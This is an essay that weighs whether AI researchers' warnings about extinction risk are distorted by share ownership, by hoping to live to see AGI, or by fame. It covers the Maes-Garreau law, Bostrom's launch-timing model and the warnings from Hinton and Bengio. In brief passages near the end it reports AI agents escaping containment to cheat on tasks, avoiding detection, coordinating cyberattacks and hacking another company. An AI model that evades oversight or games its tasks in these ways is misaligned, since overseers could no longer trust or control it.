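| Safe models that cause an alarm | 10% | 2% |
| Chance that a model is dangerous after an alarm | 50% | 74% |
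| Chance that a model is dangerous after no alarm | 1.2% | 5.4% |

An alarm is more convincing when it comes from researchers paid in shares, but they miss half the dangerous models, while researchers paid in cash miss a tenth. A false alarm causes the company some delay. If a missed danger could kill people, paying in cash is clearly better, and managers can handle the extra false alarms by retesting.

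Another objection is the expense. One commenter estimated that the large labs paid mid-level engineers and researchers $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two thirds of it in shares, and that switching 1,000 of them to cash would therefore cost roughly $600 million a year. But evaluators are a small minority, and at those rates, replacing the shares of 50 people with cash would cost about $28 million a year.

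Deciding who counts as an evaluator is harder. Scholl mainly means company leaders, safety staff and the teams that attack models to find their weaknesses. Leaders usually own the most shares and can overrule everyone else, so paying only the testers in cash would leave the largest conflict of interest in place. Commenters suggested more elaborate schemes, such as shares that pay out only if AI proves safe and hugely beneficial, or a large prize for evaluators who are proved right. Someone pointed out that only people with other income could afford to wait for the prize.

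Cash wouldn't remove career incentives either. Karpf raises this problem with the outside evaluators Amodei wants to embed in the labs. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He argues that an evaluator who sits beside Anthropic's staff and does similar work for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for a job there, and will know this while writing the reports. He compares the arrangement to Enron's relationship with Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop Enron's fraud.

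When Carlsmith announced that he was joining Anthropic, Scholl asked him why he was comfortable helping to shape Claude's character while owning shares that could fall if he judged further training unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real and said that a decision as large as dropping out of the AI race could involve a lot of money. He also admitted that he wanted the money, partly to give away and partly for security, freedom, his family and perhaps children. He planned to accept the shares for now, if he stayed long enough for them to vest, and to give them up later if he came to think he should.

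Another Anthropic employee said his shares hardly affected his judgment. He had made a legally binding pledge to give half of them to charity, and couldn't remember thinking about their value when he argued for things that would cost the company money. He thought his friends, his colleagues and a secure, prestigious job biased him far more. He conceded a reader's point that people don't notice everything that influences them. The pledge doesn't remove the conflict of interest, as he also acknowledged, because a donor still wants the donation to be large.

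Another commenter argued that whether owning shares makes a warning more convincing depends on the audience. An employee with shares can tell colleagues at Anthropic that a delay will hurt her as much as them, and they may listen. The public can't easily tell what is good for Anthropic's share price, and many people already assume that talk of extinction raises it, so they find a warning from someone with no shares more convincing.

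Carlsmith was less sure what the general rule should be. If companies kept their pay policies and people expected safety staff to refuse shares, those staff would take a very large pay cut. Researchers who care about both safety and money would then have a reason to work on making models more capable. A company could avoid that by paying its safety staff the same total in cash, as Scholl had proposed.

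## Whether hoping to see AGI in one's own lifetime biases forecasts and risk views

Even if safety staff were paid in cash, they would still have a personal stake in AGI that no employer could remove. AGI might cure diseases, make people rich or greatly extend life, but they will benefit only if it arrives before they die and doesn't kill them. This gives them a motive to believe that it will come soon and be safe.

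Hoping to see AGI in one's own lifetime could explain at most part of the warnings from the labs. It might explain why Coxon thinks superintelligence could arrive soon, but not why Coxon thinks it could kill everyone.

### The Maes-Garreau law

Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that some of her colleagues hoped to escape death by copying their minds into computers. They thought the first superhuman AI would quickly develop the technology, so they only had to stay alive until then. The dates they predicted tended to fall shortly before they could expect to die.

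Maes gave a talk in 1993 called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, she found as many people as she could who had publicly predicted that minds would be copied into computers, and compared the dates they predicted with the years in which they would turn 70. Brooks reports that the years matched for all of them. But Maes didn't write up the talk or keep the data, so nobody can check the result.

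Kevin Kelly, an editor of Wired magazine, retold the story 14 years later in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, published on The Technium. He turned it into a law named after Maes and Joel Garreau, a journalist who had noticed the same hope about other technologies. The Maes-Garreau law holds that when people make favorable predictions about future technology, they usually expect them to come true within their own lifetimes.

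This is a weaker claim than the one Maes made, because a predicted date decades before the person's death also fits it. Kelly's evidence barely supports even this. He collected all the predictions he could find of the singularity, the moment when superhuman AI makes the future impossible to imagine. Even though he assumed that the predictors would all live to 100, only about half expected it before they died.

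Kelly also suggests a cause other than wanting to be saved. People struggle to imagine the world after their own death, so they picture a future they could live in. The forecast could also cause the hope, since someone who has good reasons to expect AI in 20 years will naturally start to think about what it could do for them.

### Testing the law with people's ages

The stronger version of the law is easy to test. If people expect to live to 80 and expect AI to arrive at the end of their lives, a 30-year-old should predict it in 50 years and a 60-year-old in 20. If their expected lifespan doesn't influence their predictions, age should make little difference.

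Armstrong and Sotala (2012) ran such a test in *How We're Predicting AI*. They used a database of 257 predictions about AI that two other researchers had compiled from literature going back to the 1950s. Of these, 95 gave some indication of when AI would match human abilities. Armstrong reduced each to a single date, using the midpoint for ranges and the median answer for surveys.

For 55 of the predictions, Armstrong and Sotala could estimate how long the predictor would live, and they compared the predicted date of AI with the predictor's expected date of death. In an earlier version of the test, Sotala had assumed that everyone would live to 80, or to their current age if they were older.

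Only 12 of the 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. That is close to chance, since an even spread from 30 years before death to 30 years after it would have put about nine in that window. Sotala's earlier test also counts against the weaker version of Kelly's claim. Counting only each person's first prediction, he found that 19 people expected AI within their lifetime and 27 expected it later.

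AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a simpler test on a later version of the same data. The correlation between people's age and how many years away they expected AI to be was −0.017. Older people expected AI slightly sooner, but age accounted for only about 0.03% of the variation in forecasts.

The 2012 paper contained a serious error in a separate comparison, which had found that experts and non-experts made much the same predictions. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016), Katja Grace of AI Impacts showed that Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column in their spreadsheet. It recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction, but they took it to record whether the person was an expert. As a result, some people, including Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was a mistake. The error doesn't affect the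 lifespan result, because that test compared dates and ages and didn't use the column.

The data did show a different pattern that might reflect self-interest. Many people predicted AI about 15 to 25 years ahead, which is soon enough to make their work seem important but late enough that nobody could prove them wrong for most of their careers. When Armstrong re-sorted the predictors by occupation for Grace's correction, 54% of predictions from people working on AGI fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% from other AI researchers. Hope or career interest could explain the gap, but so could selection, since people who already expect AGI soon are more likely to choose to work on it.

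These tests can rule out a strong effect of age, but not a small one. Few of the predictions came from people whose ages were known, some people made several of them, and a few very distant dates can hide a modest correlation. The predictions were also mostly public statements, and people who expect AI soon have more reason to make one. The newest predictions were from about 2012.

### A survey of researchers

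A later survey avoids some of these problems because researchers gave their forecasts directly. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) report the answers of 289 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Most answered in late 2019. They predicted when machines would collectively be better than the typical paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks.

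The combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2060. The average respondent had finished a first degree in about 2009, so they would be in their early seventies by then. This looks much like the pattern Maes described, and a critic who knew only the averages might take it as proof of wishful thinking.

But if the law holds, older researchers should also give earlier dates than younger ones, and Zhang and colleagues found no clear sign of that. They used years since first degree as a stand-in for age. Older respondents gave slightly earlier dates, but the estimated effect was −0.089 with a standard error of 0.077, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The wording of the survey question predicted answers much more clearly.

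As another test of wishful thinking, AI Impacts had proposed checking whether people who expect AI to be good for humanity also expect it soon. Zhang and colleagues tested this and found no significant relationship, but their sample was fairly small, and only about a fifth of the people they contacted responded.

Neither test shows whether hope leads people to underestimate the danger. In the same survey, 11% of respondents were certain that human-level AI would turn out well, which is hard to justify for a technology that nobody had built. Such certainty could come from hope, or from not having thought much about the question. The analysis didn't examine whether older researchers, who have less time to wait, were more likely to be certain.

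Age has also become a less useful test as forecasts have shortened. A 30-year-old and a 60-year-old who forecast AGI within ten years can both expect to see it, so neither needs to shift the date to feel hopeful. Only people who are very old or seriously ill still have a strong personal reason to want it a few years sooner. AI Impacts adds that the original law may be true of mind copying even if it is false of human-level AI, because copying would directly save a person from death.

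### Accepting more risk without underestimating it

A researcher could have an unbiased estimate of how likely a disaster is and still want to take a much bigger gamble than other people would. Willingness to take a risk depends on what a person would gain or lose, so two people who agree on every probability can disagree about which risks to take.

Suppose a researcher has 40 years left to live. AGI would kill her immediately with probability p, and otherwise give her 200 more years. Her expected remaining life with AGI is 200 × (1 − p) years, which is more than 40 whenever p is below 80%. If she has only 8 years left, AGI increases her expected remaining life whenever p is below 96%.

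In general, she gains if p is less than 1 − (years left without AGI ÷ years left if it goes well). The limit depends heavily on how much extra life AGI would bring:

| Years left without AGI | Highest acceptable risk if AGI adds 20 years | If she would live 200 more years | If she would live 1,400 more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 33% | 80% | 97% |
| 20 | 50% | 90% | 98.6% |
| 8 | 71% | 96% | 99.4% |

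Someone who cares only about her own life expectancy could therefore believe that AGI has a 50% chance of killing everyone and still want to build it tomorrow. She doesn't need to deceive herself about the danger, and evidence that her estimate is honest wouldn't show whether other people should want her to make the decision.

Few people treat their lives this way. A coin flip that either doubles your remaining years or kills you at once leaves the expected number unchanged, but most people would refuse it even with a small bonus for winning. They value the years they already have more than extra years in the distant future. The calculation also includes only two choices, AGI now or never, when waiting might make it safer. Above all, it counts only one person's life and leaves out everyone else the gamble could kill and everyone who might have been born later.

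Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, concludes that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the risk of extinction, because people who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than would make sense for humanity. For example, a developer who is selfish in this way and will accept a risk of up to 80% won't launch a system with an 85% chance of killing everyone. If safety researchers cut the risk to 75%, he launches it, and the chance that it kills everyone rises from zero to 75%.

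### Bostrom's case for moving quickly

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made the best-known version of the life-years argument, which he applies to everyone now alive. The argument surprised many readers because he had spent much of his career warning about human extinction. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure disease and reverse aging.

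He first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If superintelligence permanently gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, people would live roughly 1,400 more years on average. Launching therefore increases life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97%. He doesn't present this as a risk that society should accept, since the model leaves out the option of waiting.

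His next model adds that option. Each year of delay gives researchers time to make the system safer, but some people die before they can benefit. The best time to wait, in years, is

(1 ÷ r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk of launching today, r is how quickly safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates without and with superintelligence, which he sets at 1 in 40 and 1 in 1,400. If the answer is zero or less, launching at once gives people the most expected years. Some of his results are:

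| Yearly reduction in risk | Risk today: 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 13.8 years |
| 50% | Wait 7 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.6 years |

The yearly reductions are relative, so a 10% reduction takes a 50% risk down to 45% after one year and about 19% after 9.4 years. Long waits make sense only when the starting risk is high and safety work makes steady but fairly slow progress. If progress is very fast, the risk soon falls enough that a long wait is unnecessary, and if there is almost none, waiting achieves little.

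Bostrom then makes the model more realistic. If people care 3% less about each additional year into the future, the best choice at a 50% risk with no prospect of safety progress changes from launching now to never launching. If they are reluctant to gamble with their lives, the best wait also tends to be longer. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study, so in many of his scenarios the best plan, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to develop AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before releasing it widely.

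He doesn't recommend a particular policy, partly because a pause could go badly in practice. For instance, development might move to less careful countries, or a temporary pause might become permanent.

The best launch date also depends on who is choosing. Bostrom points out that people who are old, sick or poor should, other things equal, want an earlier launch than people who are healthy and comfortable. Under his formula, if the risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, the average person should wait 9.4 years. Someone with 8 years left, or a death rate of 1 in 8 a year, should launch now and accept the 50% risk.

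He adds that people's stated views may not follow their interests. A grandmother might want to go slowly for her grandchildren's sake, and a young man might want to hurry for his parents'. Bostrom thinks such concerns may roughly cancel out. They could do so when estimating the best date for society as a whole, but they still make a person's age a poor guide to what that person will say.

### What the critics say it leaves out

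The strongest criticisms of Bostrom's paper concern whose interests it counts and how. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that people want more than long, pleasant lives. They also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they understand. He wrote that in the surgery comparison, a planner decides whether and when to operate, and the patient's own preferences don't count.

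Another critic in the discussion argued that the moral assumption settles the answer before the modeling begins, because if only people now alive matter and only AI can save them from death, humanity should obviously gamble almost everything on AI. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse this assumption as a complete view of ethics. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that working out what each part implies is worthwhile.

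This is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but it leaves out future generations, who could far outnumber the people alive today. If 100 more generations of 8 billion people followed ours, a delay that cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 8 billion future lives in expectation, 100 times as many as it would save among people now alive. Bostrom's model also treats a 20% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a fifth of humanity. Anyone who cares whether humanity continues would consider the 20% chance much worse, because it could end humanity.

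Another commenter pointed out that AI could bring something worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls it. Yet another noted that Bostrom examines what would happen if medicine extended life without superintelligence but never estimates how likely that is. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a reason to wait longer. If researchers could slow aging within 20 years using ordinary AI tools, a healthy 30-year-old would have much less reason to gamble on superintelligence.

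In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström is angrier. He doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000, and he objects that Bostrom never mentions asking for their consent. He also worries that Amodei will read Bostrom's paper and feel encouraged to race, although he thinks glory and ambition drive Amodei more than money does. Häggström was 58 when he wrote this, so for purely selfish reasons he should be keener on an early launch than most of the young researchers building AI, but he calls that position abhorrent.

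### Asking about the danger and the gamble separately

Häggström observes that Bostrom still considers extinction a substantial risk, but here Bostrom counts only the people alive today. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a summary of part of his 2014 book, he had already recognized that this perspective favors speed. In a 2003 paper that gave equal weight to future generations, he had shown that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they reduced the risk of extinction. His advice can therefore reverse depending on whose lives he counts, even if his estimate of the danger stays the same.

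The hope of living to see AGI therefore gives people a clear reason to favor different policies, but the evidence that it distorts their forecasts is weak. An interviewer who wants to know how this hope affects a researcher should ask both how likely AI is to kill everyone and how high that probability would have to be before the researcher would stop. Aaronson's 2% limit is an answer to the second question. If a researcher answers 10% to the first and 50% to the second, outsiders can take the 10% seriously, since the researcher may know a great deal about the danger, without accepting the 50% as a limit for everyone else.

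## The case that a senior researcher's concern is evidence

Few people can judge the technical arguments about superintelligence, so most have to decide how far to trust someone who can. A senior AI researcher is an obvious candidate because they know how the systems work and would lose colleagues' respect by raising a baseless alarm. A researcher who warns about a technology they helped invent also has to admit that their life's work may do terrible harm, which hardly anyone wants to believe.

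Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are clear examples of senior researchers who worry about AI's risks. But Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, thinks they are wrong, so seniority alone isn't enough to show who is right.

### How far a warning should move an observer

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that developers will lose control of AI, with catastrophic results, unless they change course. Suppose also that 60% of senior researchers would warn the public if this danger were real, and 30% would do so if it weren't. A warning is then twice as likely if the danger is real (a likelihood ratio of 2), so hearing one doubles the observer's odds from 1:9 to 2:9. This raises the probability from 10% to about 18%.

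A warning that hurts the speaker's own interests is rarer but more convincing. If 25% of researchers would give one when the danger was real and 5% would when it wasn't, the likelihood ratio is 5, and hearing the warning raises the probability of danger from about 10% to about 36%.

A senior researcher's silence is also evidence. In the first example, 40% of researchers would say nothing if the danger were real, and 70% would say nothing if it weren't. An observer who learns that a senior researcher has had every opportunity to warn and hasn't should lower the estimated probability of danger from 10% to about 6%.

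The ratio also depends on what the researcher says. Hinton puts the chance of extinction at 10–20%. An observer who already put the risk at 10% has little reason to apply a ratio of 5 to his warning, because that would raise their estimate to 36%, well above Hinton's own. His figure gives new information mainly to people who thought the danger was negligible. Someone who started at 1% and applied the same ratio would end up just below 5%.

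### Hinton's departure from Google

Hinton is 78 and has studied AI for more than forty years, according to 新浪网's *“AI教父”最新警告* (2026). He left Google in 2023, after more than a decade there. It is unlikely that he was acting on a grudge, because when press coverage implied that he had left to criticize the company, he replied on Twitter that he had left so that he could discuss the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google, which he thought had acted very responsibly.

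凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026) reports on Geoffrey Hinton's September 2026 interview with the BBC's Newsnight. He said he used to think an AI disaster was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now thinks it is perhaps ten or less. He thought 10% was a reasonable guess at the chance that AI wipes out humanity and that 1% would be silly, but added that nobody knows how to estimate it.

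Ma (2026) reports in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* that Hinton thinks an AI system pursuing the goal it was given may adopt intermediate goals that lead it to want people out of the way. This worry doesn't require a malicious user. Hinton has also said that humanity might have been "better off never developing it", a remark TechRadar used in the headline *It might be that we would have been better off never developing*.

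Jensen Huang of Nvidia objected in September that Hinton's 10% figure had no scientific basis. In 澎湃新闻's *“我爱辛顿，但我恨他的预测”，黄仁勋驳斥辛顿* (2026), he called it a famous scientist's personal intuition and said it misleads the public because it comes with authority. Hinton answered in a Guardian interview, which 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026) summarizes. He said he wasn't making a forecast, only trying to convey that something extremely serious could really happen. He added that you wouldn't get in a car if someone told you it had a 10% chance of overturning.

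Hinton's warning can show that someone who knows neural networks very well doesn't consider the danger remote. Huang is right that a famous person's guess is not a measurement, and Hinton more or less concedes this in his answer. Huang's own figure, a 0% chance that the world ends in 2030, isn't a measurement either.

It is less clear how much Geoffrey Hinton lost by giving his warning. He was 75 when he left Google and told MIT Technology Review that he was getting too old for detailed technical work, so he gave up less than a mid-career researcher would have. He won a Nobel Prize in 2024, which suggests that speaking out did little harm to his standing. His main loss was probably that he had to think badly of what he had built.

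### Bengio's change of mind

Bengio is the most cited scientist alive, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. His August 2023 essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, gives an unusually full account of how he changed his mind.

In 2019 Bengio read a draft of *Human Compatible*, a book in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that people could lose control of superhuman AI. He understood the argument but carried on as before, because he thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, he first looked for its mistakes, but within a month or two he was impressed by its command of language. GPT-4 then showed clear progress at deliberate reasoning, the ability he had spent years trying to give neural networks. He revised his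 estimate of the time left until human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. He also read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

Bengio found this very hard to accept. He writes that researchers want to see themselves as good people doing useful work and find it painful to think they may have contributed to something hugely destructive, so it is human nature to brush the thought aside or take comfort in reassuring arguments. He says he had been "somehow looking the other way" himself, and that some days he wished he could go back to it. He told TIME in 2023 that it was like discovering, after a lifetime of thinking you had acted well, that you had been building a bomb. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he wrote that he would "really like to be convinced that we need not worry".

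If this pull is common, few AI researchers would warn about the risks without a strong reason, so a warning from one of them should count as stronger evidence than it otherwise would. But someone who believes the risks are serious could also use the pull to dismiss anyone who disagrees. Bengio partly guards against this by writing that biases probably affect his own thinking too, and that people on both sides should examine why they feel certain.

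GPT-4 can explain why Bengio moved human-level AI from centuries away to as little as five years. A skeptic might reply that emotion changed his mind, since he told the World Economic Forum (2026) that he had thought about his one-year-old grandchild and what the world would be like in 20 years. The article describes the moment as more emotional than intellectual. Love for a grandchild can't explain the new timeline, but it seems to have made him act on a danger that he had previously understood only in the abstract.

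Bengio's views in 2026 combine alarm with some hope. In January he told Fortune (2026) that his latest research pointed to a technical solution to the biggest risks, and that his optimism had risen "by a big margin". By September, after OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, he warned that humanity was losing control. He said in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but "offer no convincing technical solutions". Someone could believe both that a solution is within reach and that the companies aren't using it.

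Both messages also help LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded in 2025 to build trustworthy AI, because an organization that offers a solution gains when people fear the problem and believe the solution will work. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that LawZero has received CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany. The money is a reason to give a little less weight to what Bengio says now, though it can't explain why he changed his mind two years before LawZero existed.

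### Warnings that come from the same source

An observer who hears Hinton's warning and then Bengio's can multiply the odds by 5 twice, raising the probability from 10% to 74%, only if each man would have been just as likely to give his warning whatever the other did.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman explained the problem in his 2001 paper *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. Once you know the guru's view, you learn nothing more by hearing it from a thousand followers, because they would have agreed with him whether he was right or wrong. Most colleagues don't defer to each other like this, but they may have read the same books or persuaded one another. An observer who hears a second warning should therefore ask how likely it was given the first.

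| How the second warning arose | Likelihood ratio of the second warning | Probability after both |
|---|---|---|
| The second researcher repeats whatever the first says | 1 | 36% |
| After hearing the first, the second would warn 60% of the time if the danger were real and 50% if not | 1.2 | 40% |
| The second reached the view independently | 5 | 74% |

Bengio's essay shows that he belongs somewhere in the middle. He credits Hinton with the argument that a machine with human-level intelligence would automatically become superhuman, because computers can copy what they learn to one another. People exchange about 39 bits of information a second when they talk, and computers exchange far more. He also writes that Russell's book made him more aware of the danger. But he did not change his mind until more than three years later, when watching a machine do something he had been working on himself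 persuaded him.

Long lists of signatures raise the same difficulty. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* that in October Hinton joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI. The signatures are good evidence that concern is widespread, but many of the signers will have learned the arguments from Hinton, Bengio and Russell.

### When an equally senior researcher disagrees

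LeCun spent a year in Hinton's group in Toronto in the 1980s, and Bengio later worked with LeCun at Bell Labs. Despite this shared background, LeCun told the BBC in 2023 that the fear of AI taking over the world was "preposterously ridiculous". He thinks systems trained mainly on text understand too little about the physical world to match people. He also thinks people who expect machines to seek power are projecting human nature onto them. He expects engineers to make AI safe as they develop it, and not to build a design that turns out to be dangerous. He compares this to jet engines, which engineers made safe even though nobody in 1930 could have explained how.

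Goldman suggested five things that a non-expert can examine when experts disagree: the experts' arguments and replies, their interests and biases, their past records, how many other experts agree with each of them, and what others think of their competence.

Hinton, LeCun and Bengio won the same award for the same work, so competence is no reason to trust one over the others. Hinton's views are slightly less open to suspicion of self-interest, since LeCun runs an AI company and Bengio runs LawZero. Even so, LeCun's doubts about language models were awkward for him at Meta, which was spending heavily on them. His new company takes a different approach, so the same doubts now help to sell it.

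Hinton expects harm from a system that removes obstacles to an ordinary goal, even if it has no desire to dominate anyone. LeCun's point that people project a human desire for dominance onto AI therefore doesn't answer him. LeCun's better reply is that engineers can build limits into the system's goals. Bengio doubts that they can do this reliably with neural networks. He told the World Economic Forum there are theoretical reasons to be almost sure that such systems "won't behave well". This disagreement is technical, and further research could narrow it.

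LeCun's claim that engineers won't build dangerous designs is less plausible now that frontier labs say openly that they are building systems they don't know how to control.

### Building AI and predicting what it will do

None of the three has an impressive forecasting record. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would clearly outperform them within five years. He later said he had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction. In early 2022 LeCun said that text could never teach a language model that an object on a table moves when you push the table. ChatGPT could answer questions like that by the end of the year. Bengio has said he was wrong by decades.

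Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues write in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the AI researchers they surveyed may lack forecasting skill or knowledge of the non-technical factors that matter. They still think AI researchers are among the people best placed to make educated guesses.

This objection matters more for some parts of the forecast than for others. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI surpasses people within a few decades, and a 50% chance that nobody can reliably control it by then. Extinction also requires companies and governments to release it anyway and fail to contain it. If the chance of that is 30%, the overall risk is 12%, but if it is 5%, the overall risk is 2%. Forty years of work on neural networks should help a researcher estimate the first two probabilities, but a historian of arms control might be better at estimating the third.

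The objection also applies more to estimates than to decisions. Bengio recalls that in 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi gave a nuclear chain reaction a 10% chance. Fermi thought the cautious course was to play the possibility down, while his fellow physicist Leo Szilard thought it was to assume a chain reaction would happen and take precautions. They could have agreed on the 10% and still disagreed about what caution required. Similarly, when Bengio told the podcast host Wiblin that even a 1% chance of something going "really, really bad" was unacceptable, he was describing how much risk he would tolerate.

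### What the press selects, and what a warning earns

Journalists prefer to interview alarmed experts, which can make a warning almost worthless as evidence. Imagine 100 senior researchers, of whom 40 would be alarmed if the danger were real and 20 if it weren't. An observer who picks one at random is twice as likely to find an alarmed researcher if the danger is real. But a journalist looking for three alarmed researchers could find them in either case, so those three interviews should hardly change the observer's mind.

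In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues argue that the public debate amplifies a few prominent scientists and technology leaders. Only about 3% of the researchers they surveyed named existential risk as their biggest worry. But someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% might well worry more about job losses, so we can infer little from this about how likely researchers think extinction is.

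The press can also exaggerate what a scientist said. In May 2023 the BBC reported in a headline that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work, and *Bengio, Too, Anxious About AI Risks*, an article from Andrew Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, repeated the claim. Bengio says he never made the statement. He had told the BBC that the situation was emotionally challenging for people who had built their careers and identities around doing something useful.

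An observer can avoid much of this problem by choosing whom to ask before finding out what they think. The three people who won the Turing Award for deep learning are a natural choice, and two of them, Hinton and Bengio, are alarmed. With the numbers above, that result is three times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't, which would raise the probability that it is real from 10% to 25%. The actual increase should be smaller, because the two men influenced each other.

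Attention is also a reward, even for a retired scientist with no salary at stake. Suppose it made researchers like Hinton willing to give a warning against their own interests 15% of the time when the danger wasn't real, instead of 5%. The likelihood ratio would fall from 5 to 1.7, and the warning would raise the probability that the danger is real to only about 16%. But Hinton was already famous and could have spent his retirement accepting praise for the technology. He also keeps telling interviewers that nobody knows the real probability, which is likely to attract less attention than a confident prediction.

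### Who feels certain about a technology

While studying the history of nuclear missile guidance for his 1990 book *Inventing Accuracy*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie noticed that the people who designed and tested the guidance systems had doubts about them, because they knew how many assumptions lay behind the published accuracy figures. People who were committed to the missiles but didn't do this technical work had far fewer doubts, while opponents of the program had many. Uncertainty was lowest at a middle distance from the work, a dip MacKenzie called the "certainty trough".

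Hinton helped build the technology and admits that nobody can estimate the risk, which fits MacKenzie's pattern. Huang, whose company depends on AI but is best known for making chips, is much more confident. An investor who is certain that superintelligence will arrive by 2030 may also be in the trough. LeCun is an exception, since he is about as close to the research as anyone and has few doubts. The pattern is a reason to distrust confident people one step away from the research, whether they expect disaster or safety.

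O'Donovan and colleagues say their survey supports this idea, and that the researchers closest to AI are more uncertain about it. The evidence is thin, because they compared researchers with the British public and not with executives or investors. Asked what text and images companies should be allowed to train on, 5% of researchers answered "don't know", compared with 25% of the public in a separate survey.

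### Why a motive doesn't refute a claim

In many arguments about AI warnings, people treat a speaker's motive for giving a warning as proof that it is false. Philosophers call this fallacy a circumstantial *ad hominem*. It is a fallacy because whether AI is dangerous depends on the AI and how people handle it, not on why anyone talks about it.

Motives matter when the speaker asks for trust. Suppose a roofer says your roof is rotten and offers to replace it for $9,000. His profit is a reason to get a second opinion if he only tells you this from the driveway, but it has no bearing on what you see if he takes you up the ladder and pushes a screwdriver through the beam.

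Some warnings about AI come with evidence that readers can check. Bengio's September 2026 post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, starts from recent incidents in which agents escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, tried to avoid detection and coordinated cyberattacks. It links to investigations by other organizations, so readers can verify the facts without trusting him. Coxon's report that senior colleagues express fear in private is harder to check. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* calls such warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", but adds that it seems reckless to ignore people who see unreleased models.

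A strong motive brings the likelihood ratio of bare testimony closer to 1. If a critic proved that Hinton would have given his warning whatever the evidence showed, the ratio would be exactly 1, and an observer who had started at 10% should go back to 10%. The estimate should not fall to zero, though many critics act as if it should, because a warning he would have given anyway isn't evidence of safety either. Scribner (2026), in *Enough predictions*, reports Huang's complaint that predictions of doom "are hurtful", but that has no bearing on whether they are correct.

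A speaker's motives still matter when judging an argument, because a biased speaker can present only the evidence that helps their case. The usual remedy is to hear from an opponent with different interests, so hearing from LeCun is useful even to people who think he is wrong.

### Whether concern rises with seniority

If knowledge of AI leads people to worry, the most senior researchers should worry most. Samuel Marks says they generally do at Anthropic. Grace and colleagues found no such pattern when they surveyed published AI researchers in 2023. They asked respondents for the probability that AI able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would have an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction.

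| Group | Share who gave at least a 5% chance |
|---|---|
| All respondents | 57.8% |
| More than 1,000 citations | 59.0% |
| More than 10,000 citations | 56.3% |
| Started a doctorate by 2003 | 54.7% |
| At least 10 years in their field | 51.4% |
| At least 20 years in their field | 48.0% |

Researchers with more citations were about as concerned as everyone else, and those with the most experience were slightly less concerned. Researchers with over 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average person invited, so the most eminent are underrepresented.

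Marks and the survey could both be right. Seniority at Anthropic brings access to unreleased models and internal test results, while a professor with 10,000 citations may see only what the public sees. The survey also took place in October 2023, long before agents began breaking into other companies' systems. If better information explains the difference, the worry of Anthropic's senior staff is valuable evidence for outsiders.

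But a selection effect could also make concern rise with seniority. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because of concerns about safety, and people who join a company early often end up running it. If all 10 of a company's founders are very worried about extinction, and so are half of the 90 people it hires later, concern will rise with seniority even if nobody has learned anything alarming on the job. The company may also promote people who share its founders' outlook.

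Anthropic could find out whether inside information changes employees' views of AI risk by asking for their risk estimates when they join and again after they gain access to more sensitive information. If the same people became more worried, outsiders would have good reason to pay attention. Marks described only a general impression of his colleagues, so we can't tell whether their concern comes from what they learned or from what they already believed.

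In the survey, respondents who had thought a lot about the question gave a median extinction risk of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. Thinking about the danger may have made them more worried, but people who are already worried have more reason to think about it, as Grace and colleagues point out about a similar result.

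## What surveys and forecasting panels show about expert risk estimates

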